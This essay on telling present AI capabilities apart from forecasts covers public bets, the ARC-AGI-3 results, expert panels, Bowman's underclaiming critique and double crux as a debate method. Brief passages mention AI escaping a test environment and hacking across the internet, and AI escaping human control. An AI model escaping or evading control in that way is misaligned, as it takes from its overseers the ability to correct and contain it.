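The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 because the superforecasters revised their forecasts more than the experts did. The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. Nine months of unexpectedly fast progress brought the forecasts of the two groups who follow the evidence for the panel every month closer together, but hardly changed those of the public, most of whom rarely use AI at work, according to Gallup.

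On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than experts do. Their median forecast is that AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. Assuming that AGI arrives this century, they expect it in 2047 and the experts in 2050. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts did, though the two projects drew on different people and different kinds of expert.

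Average forecasts can converge without individual forecasts converging. In the nine months between the two surveys, 15% of participants raised their forecast of AI's impact by more than a full level, while 11% lowered it by as much after seeing the same events. Those who lowered it may have been impressed by the models but disappointed by how little had changed around them. Disagreement was also never mainly between professional groups. When the institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on each question, 7.8% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between individual experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

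New results can also make the panel's forecasts outdated before the survey closes. In late April 2026, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success, and the median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Two public bets

People who bet have to agree beforehand on what would prove each of them wrong. In June 2022, when OpenAI's DALL-E 2 tended to jumble the parts of complicated pictures, Scott Alexander guessed that a few months of research would fix most such problems. A reader who went by Vitor thought that a real fix would require a model of the world that these systems lacked. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of the $100 bet that followed. The two chose five requests, one of them for a stained-glass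 image of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder that is holding a key. In June 2025 the best image generator would have ten tries at each request. Alexander would win if, for three of the five, at least one picture was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any dispute.

Alexander claimed victory after only three months, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Readers protested, and professional graders at Surge, a company that labels data for AI developers, judged that the pictures met one of the five requests. In January 2024 they judged that DALL-E 3 met two. On 1 June 2025 ChatGPT's 4o model got all five right on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Vitor had been wrong about what the systems could learn, but they took well over two years to learn it, not the few months Alexander first expected.

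Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known critic of generative AI, replied the next day in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that this showed AI had mastered the underlying skill of building a whole correctly out of its parts. Developers can train a model on any known request, and these five had been public for three years. When Marcus asked the same model to draw five figures on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, it made mistakes on all four attempts. Alexander had also found a request for a more crowded picture that the model couldn't get quite right.

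Marcus has a larger bet of his own, with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they agreed on in December 2024. These range from following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh, through writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, to making a Nobel-calibre discovery with little or no human help. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those stakes, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000) to break even on average. Both men warn readers not to infer Marcus's own estimate of the odds from the stakes.

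The bet is still open. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks, in remarks reproduced in the forum discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*. He is a party to the bet, and the judges have not ruled on any task. At least one task looks close. It requires AI to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it, which resembles what ARC-AGI-3 tests. But two others require writing a Pulitzer-calibre book and an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which have no automatic check. Brundage can lose only two tasks, so if the judges reject both works, he has to win the other eight.

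### A claim that expired in eight months

In March 2026, the leading AI models failed at simple games that people pick up without help. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games with no instructions or stated goal, so players have to explore, work out what counts as winning and apply what they learn to harder levels. Untrained people solved all 135 environments, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize (2026) reported a score of 0.26% for frontier AI.

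By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% in ARC Prize's tests on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The climb took about eight months. Randomised medical trials of language models have a median lag of 21 months, so a typical one would have missed it.

Either November score refutes the claim from March, but people can still disagree about which score to use. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mike Knoop of ARC Prize, explains that the designers wanted to exclude the hand-built aids that researchers had used to help AI win at Go and the video game Dota. A sceptic can say that an adapted setup restores some of that help, so 70.3% is the fair figure. A company deciding what to buy may care more about the 100%, because it can adapt its own setup too. The remaining dispute is about how much help a model may have before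 its success no longer counts as its own.

### Why people go on arguing

Dean Ball, quoted in *The Three AI Pills*, is frustrated that people still debate whether AI will soon make mathematical breakthroughs by itself, or break out of a test environment and hack its way across the internet. He thinks this debate was reasonable a couple of years ago, but that events have long since settled both questions. Some of these people haven't noticed because they judge AI by models they tried years ago. Others, Mowshowitz writes, "move the goalposts but don't change the game" when AI gains an ability.

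Alexander had already described this cycle in *My Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten. A critic, usually Marcus, shows that a new system fails at some trivial task and concludes that the task needs true intelligence. A bigger system of the same kind then does the task, and the critic finds a slightly less trivial one that it can't do. In this account, the critic never loses the argument because each success refutes only the latest example.

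Marcus has a good answer, at least for the image bet, because a test can turn out to be a poor measure. If a model can pass by practising on published requests, a pass no longer shows the general skill, and a fresh set of requests is a better test. In June 2022, before losing, he wrote in a reply to Alexander that what mattered was whether the general kind of failure recurred, not whether a model still failed on particular phrases. A critic who discards a test after the result and offers no new prediction that could turn out false has given up forecasting. Marcus did offer one, predicting that similar failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

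Benchmark organisers openly revise their tests as AI improves. ARC Prize plans to release a new version every year up to the fifth, each aimed at whatever gap between people and AI is then the largest, so AI could score low on next year's version despite its progress on this one. Someone who reads only the newest score could conclude each year that AI still can't reason.

Other people won't accept any forecast until it has come true. In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer said he would take extreme claims about AI's consequences seriously only when someone could show him those consequences in the present. A person who follows that rule can accept every advance once it has happened and still never treat it as evidence about the next one, however many forecasts come due. But in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer did offer to bet on the following three years.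 Because the wager was about effects, he could lose every argument over benchmarks and still expect to win it.

Often the date that matters is further off. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan bet Eliezer Yudkowsky that the world would not end before 1 January 2030. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026) describes a similar bet with Greg Colburn. Since nobody could collect after the end of the world, the optimist pays first. Caplan has given Colburn $250, and Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if people are still here in 2030. Leaving interest aside, Colburn comes out ahead on average only if the chance of the world ending by then is above 50%.

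Caplan grants that AI has developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected, and says this ought to make believers in doom more confident. He still scoffs at the idea that AI will kill everyone, and he prefers the new bet to the old one because it doubles his money in under four years instead of 12. If the world still exists on January 1, 2030, both men he bet against will owe him money, but that outcome wouldn't contradict a forecast of catastrophe in 2040.

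## How to keep present and future claims apart

Scott Alexander and Vitor could settle their bet about image generators because they had agreed on five requests, a deadline and a judge. Most claims about AI include none of these, but writers can supply them and readers can ask for them. Two people in a debate can add similar structure by discussing present abilities, forecasts and values one at a time. There is moderate evidence that this kind of structure helps people understand each other, but very little evidence that it makes them agree.

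### Reporting what a model did

A claim about present capability should name the model, the date, the task and the setup, including the prompt, tools, reasoning setting and number of attempts. For example, "AI can't make a decent chart" becomes "In October 2026 Fable 5.1, given plenty of examples to copy, made a chart for Epoch that was too crowded to read easily." If a model failed, a report should say it did not do the task in this test. Saying it "cannot" do the task adds a forecast that no better prompt, extra tool or newer model would change the result, which few tests can support.

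*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), by the computer scientist Samuel Bowman, warns about research that makes the best AI systems look much less capable than they are. Its main example is a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who altered the passages in a reading test so that they fooled the leading systems but not people. The best system scored 81 out of 100 on the original test and 39 on the altered one. By 2019 a newer model scored 89 and 69. Yet a prize-winning 2020 paper still cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems".

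Bowman also sampled ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed language models. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and half covered only BERT, from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could have studied with almost the same methods, got 96% right. Ten papers are too few to show how common it was to study outdated models, but Gringras and Salahshoor found a similar lag in thousands of papers five years later.

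Some failures come from how researchers build the test. If they keep only the questions a particular model gets wrong, that model scores 0% however good it is. A careful person could also score 0% on a test built this way, because people disagree about some answers and the researchers could keep only the questions on which that person was in the minority.

Bowman therefore proposes that anyone who reports a model's failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much less capable than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. One of his worries is that a company that sees a system working well will stop listening to researchers who say it understands nothing, and may then ignore them when they correctly warn that it is biased.

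Bowman considers overclaiming, the opposite mistake, just as real. He cites a 2018 paper that claimed human parity in machine translation, though several later studies found that the result fell far short of what most people would understand by that phrase. He chose not to propose a matching rule for successes, because developers tend to repeat old successes with each new model, while few people go back to check old failures. That was reasonable for benchmarks in 2021, but it is less reassuring now that companies announce single impressive runs, such as Fable 5.2's operating system. A fair report of a success would also include how many attempts the model had, how much help and computing power it used, and whether the task was public beforehand.

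### Stating a forecast

Vague words keep a forecast from being proved wrong. Philip Tetlock and his colleagues point out in *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9. A forecaster whose prediction fails can also say that the event almost happened, or that it will happen eventually. Even experts who agree on a phrase may mean different things by it. In the 1950s, Sherman Kent of the CIA found that analysts who had all approved the phrase "serious possibility" took it to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance (retold in Sabien's *Double Crux*).

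A forecast therefore needs a date, a probability and criteria for judging whether it came true. It should also separate capability, adoption and effect, because each can happen without the next. For example, "AI will soon replace paralegals" might be split into three forecasts, here with invented numbers.

| Kind of claim | Forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | By the end of 2028, an AI system completes 200 tasks from paralegals' real work, and supervising lawyers accept at least 90% of the results unedited | 70% |
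| Adoption | By the end of 2029, at least half of large American law firms tell an annual survey that AI does most of this work | 40% |
| Effect | By the end of 2030, official statistics count at least 30% fewer paralegals than in 2025 | 25% |

Writing the forecasts down separately exposes assumptions that the slogan hides. Suppose this forecaster sees only a 2% chance of such a fall in employment if AI can't do the work. To reach 25% overall, the forecaster must think the fall has about a 35% chance if AI can do it:

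0.70 × 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.02 ≈ 0.25

Someone else could give the capability a 30% chance and also put the overall chance of the fall in paralegals' jobs at 25%, but only by giving the fall a 79% chance if the capability arrives. The two would agree on the overall chance until an AI passed the test, and then disagree sharply.

When a claim depends on a condition, the writer should state the condition, preferably as something that a public body already measures. In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill that would let unemployment benefits last 52 weeks, compared with up to 26 weeks now, once the unemployment rate reached 8.5% (Blake 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Wyden cited the fear of AI job losses, but the longer benefits would not depend on whether AI caused the unemployment. A senator who thinks that fear is groundless can therefore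 vote for the same bill and expect it to cost little.

### Five published claims, rewritten

Rewriting a published claim in this form shows what its author left unspecified. In the versions below, p and q stand for probabilities the author didn't give.

In October 2025 the economist Cunningham wrote, "Forecasting markets expect big capabilities, small impacts." A fuller version would be that in October 2025 the median forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, were for rapid gains in AI capability but fairly flat economic measures, such as the labour force participation of Americans aged 25 to 54. These forecasts answered separate questions, and nobody had asked what participation would be if the capabilities arrived. Cunningham notes that smooth forecasts could also hide uncertainty or disagreement. A forecaster who saw a 30% chance that participation would fall from 83% to 40%,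 and otherwise expected no change, would still give a median of 83%.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) returned to the warning when Wyden introduced his bill. A more precise version of the warning might read: "There is a p% chance that American unemployment will reach 10% in some month before June 2030, mainly because of AI." Without a value for p, "could" commits him to very little. Blake notes that widespread unemployment from AI has not yet materialised, but a forecast of one to five years can't be proven wrong before 2030.

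Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% also needs a premise to connect the two figures. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so a rise in unemployment from 4% to 10% would put about 10 million more people out of work, and a rise to 20% about 27 million. For those people to be half of all entry-level white-collar workers, there would have to be between 20 million and 54 million such workers, and none of those who lost their jobs could have found another. If there are fewer such workers, AI would also have to eliminate other kinds of job.

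Narayanan, a critic of dramatic forecasts, told Ajeya Cotra in April 2025 that whatever happens inside AI companies, "the impact on the rest of the world will be gradual" (Cotra and Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*). His prediction could be made more precise: "Even if AI does most of the research inside AI companies by 2030, there is a p% chance that the American economy will grow by less than 5% in every year up to 2035." The 5% threshold is only one possible way to define "gradual". Because the forecast is about adoption and effects, no benchmark score can refute it. "Whatever happens" was stronger than his actual view, since he said later in the conversation that he would change his mind substantially if AI companies were seen giving their systems broad authority over staff decisions and money.

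*The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers*, an October 2025 report by Senator Bernie Sanders's minority staff on the Senate HELP Committee, said that AI and automation "could replace nearly 100 million jobs over the next ten years", or about three-fifths of all American jobs. The figure came from asking ChatGPT to review the government's descriptions of every occupation and predict which tasks AI and automation could do. The claim can therefore be restated as "In 2025 ChatGPT predicted that machines would be able to do enough of the tasks in nearly 100 million Americans' jobs to replace them by 2035." This is one chatbot's forecast of capability. It includes 89% of fast-food and counter workers, whose replacement would require robots as well as software, and it leaves out costs, customers' preferences and any new jobs. Sanders's office announced the report in *Sanders Releases Report on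 Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers*, which changed "replace" to "eliminate", a word that sounds even more like a forecast of effects.

In a Senate speech on 2 December 2026, Sanders combined a condition, a forecast and an effect. He said that "if AI becomes smarter than human beings", which he said most scientists believed could happen very soon, there was a real possibility that it would escape human control and threaten humanity's existence (Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026)). This would be easier to judge as two sentences: "There is a p% chance that by 2030 AI will outperform the best people at nearly everything. If it does, there is a q% chance that people will lose control of it." Scientists who put p at 5% and at 80% would both agree that it "could happen". The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected AGI around 2050, assuming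 it arrives this century. If p is 20% and q is 10%, the chance of losing control in this way is 2%, and a listener can dispute either number without disputing the other.

### An order for a debate

People who disagree about AI can work through these kinds of claim in order:

1. Agree on what present systems do.
2. Exchange forecasts of capability, with dates and probabilities.
3. Suppose that one forecast comes true ("suppose it could do X by 2030") and argue about what would follow.
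4. Name cruxes.
5. Turn to values.

The order puts the questions with the best evidence first and leaves values until the two people know which disagreements remain. It can also reveal that they don't disagree. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about AI and jobs from Lex Fridman's podcast, and found that only 37% of 2,358 pairs contradicted each other. One person could have held both views in the other pairs.

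How much time to spend on each step depends on the subject. Koçak and colleagues also looked for root disagreements, the ones that would remain if the others were settled. On jobs, forecasts made up 48% of these, beliefs about causes 38%, present facts 8% and values 7%. On AI companionship, forecasts made up only 11%. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman don't dispute that the companions reduced loneliness in her data, but they disagree over whether comfort from a machine is the same good as comfort from a person. The percentages are rough because language models sorted the disagreements and podcast guests aren't typical of the public.

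Cotra and Narayanan's conversation has material for all five steps, though they didn't follow this order. Cotra worries that very capable AI could arrive suddenly. Narayanan thinks that AI's need to learn from real-world use limits how fast it can develop.

They agreed about much of the present. In April 2025 agents were not reliable enough for errands such as booking travel. Narayanan found research tools more useful than shopping agents, because a mistake in a draft does less harm than a mistaken purchase. He also plays rock-paper-scissors with each new model, lets it go first and wins every time. OpenAI's o3-mini identified that he was choosing his moves to beat it but still mishandled the turn-taking. This example specifies a model, a task and a setup, and makes no claim about what a later model will do.

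Cotra and Narayanan forecast AI capabilities differently, but neither gave probabilities. Cotra saw "a good chance" that within a few years companies would be using AI almost entirely for further AI research, which would delay its effects on everyone else. She worried that these companies might reach very general AI mostly by training it on simulations and their own internal work. In her example, ten million practice runs on video games might cut the number of real-world examples an AI needs to become a lawyer from ten million to 10,000. Narayanan expected change over decades. Both forecasters could have estimated the probability of the same event, for example that by the end of 2027 an agent trained almost entirely in a laboratory would book the right flight on ordinary websites in 95 of 100 attempts.

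Narayanan objects that such yes-or-no questions are too narrow. He would rather compare whole worldviews by collecting many indicators and having people judge which worldview fits them better. This keeps one technicality from settling a large dispute, as happened when 15 programming problems decided a forecast. But it works only if both sides choose the indicators and the judges beforehand. Otherwise each side will conclude that its own worldview fits better.

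Cotra then asked Narayanan to suppose that a randomised trial had shown AI could guide ordinary high-school students through making smallpox. He doubted that the world would reach that point without warning, and preferred tighter checks on the sale of materials to a pause in AI development. When she asked him to suppose that it had happened without warning, he said some form of pause could be warranted if the evidence was compelling and if pausing would keep the ability from attackers, which it wouldn't if freely downloadable models were nearly as good. They were close on policy under that supposition, but disagreed about how likely such a result was to come without earlier signs.

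Narayanan named several things that would change his mind, including an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell, and a general assistant that, by 2026, worked well as soon as someone switched it on. In cybersecurity, he would consider slowing down if better AI began to help attackers more than defenders. He suggested measuring this with contests between automated attack and defence systems, like one that the American defence research agency DARPA ran until 2016. Cotra said she would feel safer if every job required an AI to learn from billions of examples, because harms would then appear in small forms first.

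The discussion turned to values when Cotra asked whether to restrict open models in 2025, so that a pause would still be possible if a trial went badly in 2027. She saw great benefits in open models and found the question confusing. Narayanan doubted that the restriction would pass a cost-benefit test, and said such a test would miss something anyway, because limiting people's freedom differs in kind from paying for more research. He also predicted that governments would lose legitimacy if they imposed heavy restrictions to prevent speculative harms, which the two could have discussed as a forecast. Both wanted AI companies to disclose much more about how they use AI internally, though neither gave up their main forecast.

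### Double crux

The idea of looking for a shared crux comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, or CFAR, a nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning. Its staff developed *double crux* in the 2010s, and Duncan Sabien wrote the first full public explanation. Suppose one person believes A and another believes that A is false. They look for a statement B with three properties:

- They disagree about B too.
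- The person who believes A would stop believing it if B turned out to be false.
- The other person would start believing A if B turned out to be true.

In CFAR's example, two people disagree about whether pupils should wear school uniforms. Their crux is whether uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes, which is easier to investigate. If that question is still too abstract, they look for a crux of it, and continue until they reach something they can check.

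CFAR advises people to define their terms and attach numbers first, because this resolves some disagreements. Each person should then write down their cruxes before hearing the other's. Once they find a shared crux, B, they imagine it turning out true, then false, to check whether they would change their minds. Sabien considers the exercise a success if both end up accepting the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about B.

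Cotra and Narayanan come close to a double crux on whether skill learned from easily collected data transfers to messy real-world tasks. If it transfers well, Narayanan loses his main reason to expect a speed limit, and if it transfers badly, Cotra has less reason to fear a sudden jump. Blake and Yael, the pair from the study of AI risk, had no double crux, since even their best question was a crux only for Yael.

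Two people using double crux look for answers in what they already believe, which can be a weakness. A reader of Sabien's essay described practitioners who used it to argue about whether a surgeon was cutting correctly, though none of them had studied medicine. They looked for testable beliefs among themselves when they needed a textbook. Two people arguing about AI from memories of an old chatbot would do better to spend an hour with a current model. Lawmakers sometimes need new evidence too. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) describes a Republican and a Democratic senator working together to get better figures on AI's effect on jobs. They can both want those figures whatever they expect them to show.

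### Whether structure changes minds

Researchers have tested parts of this approach, but apparently not the whole sequence. The best evidence on AI itself comes from the eight-week collaboration between people concerned about extinction and sceptics. By the end, participants could describe each other's arguments well, but their forecasts had barely changed.

Evidence from forecasting tournaments is a little more encouraging. The psychologists Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes suspected that turning opinions into probabilities would make people's politics more moderate, because forecasters have to replace stark either-or claims with degrees of belief and then see how accurate they were (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization*, 2018). In a two-year tournament on American domestic events, people who actively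 made forecasts held less polarised policy views than people who didn't, and they also thought the other side was more moderate, according to a summary by Good Judgment, a forecasting company that Tetlock co-founded. Some of the difference may reflect who was willing to keep forecasting for two years. The study also wasn't about AI, where fewer questions can be settled within two years.

Sabien admitted in CFAR's handbook that double crux had "yet to receive formal study". One reader suspected that *Double Crux* works, if at all, mainly by giving people a goal other than winning, and that the crux itself adds little. *Testing the Efficacy of Disagreement Resolution Techniques*, a proposal from before the 2020 American election, describes a controlled experiment that could check this. The experiment would randomly assign pairs of people who disagree about a question with a definite answer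 to receive no special instructions, general advice on useful conversation, or training in double crux. Comparing the last two groups would show whether double crux helps more than general advice.

The proposal would measure accuracy separately from agreement, since a pair can converge on the wrong answer. Someone whose confidence in the right answer rises from 20% to 50% gains two bits of evidence, because their odds have quadrupled from one to four to even. Someone who moves the other way gets a negative score, even if the conversation was friendly. The proposal reports no results.

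A recent experiment on language models suggests that naming cruxes in advance may be harder than it looks. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast 59 college basketball games, nine times each, using scouting reports on the teams. They then compared pairs of forecasts to find the factual questions on which the forecasts differed, and asked a model that had read all the reports to predict those questions. For one game, the model predicted that free throws would matter, but the forecasts differed over questions such as how many turnovers one team had forced.

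The models' predicted cruxes matched the real ones less often than randomly shuffled lists would have, and the same was true for 15 forecasts of world events. Taking cruxes from a single finished forecast worked better but still missed many. People may know their own minds better than these models did. Even so, it would be sensible for each side in a debate to write out a full forecast with reasons before naming cruxes, and then compare the reasons.

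Written forecasts also help people learn from their mistakes. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a 2025 discussion with Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil looked back at predictions he had made in a similar dialogue in November 2023. They were specific enough to check, so he could conclude that he had been too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics and about how fast the leading companies' revenue would grow.

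### Where the method fails

The method needs a scenario that both people understand in the same way. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the idea of AGI had become "watered down" as it became popular. On a panel she joined in New York, the moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do, and asked who thought it more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight people raised their hands. Cotra didn't, though she worries more than most about sudden change, and she suspects that many people now use the term for something much weaker. If so, people who began a debate with "suppose we get AGI by 2030" would be imagining different machines.

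More careful wording doesn't always help, because some abilities exist only relative to competitors. Narayanan questions what it would mean for an AI to be able to run a successful company. If one copy can do it, every rival can use another copy, and nobody has an advantage. Cotra gives a similar example from software. Once AI can solve one kind of programming problem, programmers hand over all problems of that kind. The problems left for people are the ones AI can't solve, so the share of real problems that AI solves can stay low however good it becomes. For such abilities, it is better to suppose that AI passes a fixed test than that it solves some share of problems or succeeds against rivals.

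Some people reject a hypothetical outright. Narayanan accepted the smallpox case, but he refused to discuss a world in which AI runs companies entirely. He thinks people today can't reason usefully about it, just as nobody in the 1770s could have predicted electricity or computers. That is a fair objection to detailed predictions but a weaker one to broad questions, since someone in the 1770s could have asked what would happen to weavers if machines did their work. The best response is usually to propose a hypothetical closer to the present. Narayanan was willing to consider a world in which AI systems inside AI companies made purchasing decisions and led teams, and he said it would change his views.

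Interests can distort forecasts. Someone who wants to win an argument has a reason to hide its weak points, and Sabien describes people burying their real crux in a list of eleven supporting reasons. A company gains from expectations of rapid progress when it is raising money and from reassurance when it is talking to worried voters. Researchers who want to stop the use of harmful systems may be tempted to exaggerate the systems' failures, which is one of Bowman's explanations for underclaiming. If asked for a probability, such people may give a misleading one. A bet or a published track record gives them more to lose by doing so. Without either, the method can still help the audience see which premises two speakers dispute, even if neither speaker will ever concede.

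Present and future claims are hardest to separate when a description of the present implies a prediction. In 2025 both Cotra and Narayanan saw that agents could do impressive things but couldn't be trusted with errands. Narayanan calls this a gap between capability and reliability, which suggests that engineers will have to close it slowly, one application at a time. Cotra thinks that a few abilities were missing, such as noticing one's own mistakes and learning from a handful of examples, and that once AI has them, reliability could follow quickly in many areas at once. Both descriptions fit the evidence from 2025 but imply very different forecasts, so two people who used them could think they had agreed on the present without noticing that they disagreed about the future.

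Conversely, a sentence can sound like a prediction without making one. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, which they define as a relation between language and something outside it. Bowman accepts the argument under that definition, but notes that it doesn't imply anything about how well such a system will translate or answer questions. Other researchers cited it as though it showed what models would get wrong. In either case, it helps to ask the speaker which task they expect next year's best model to fail.
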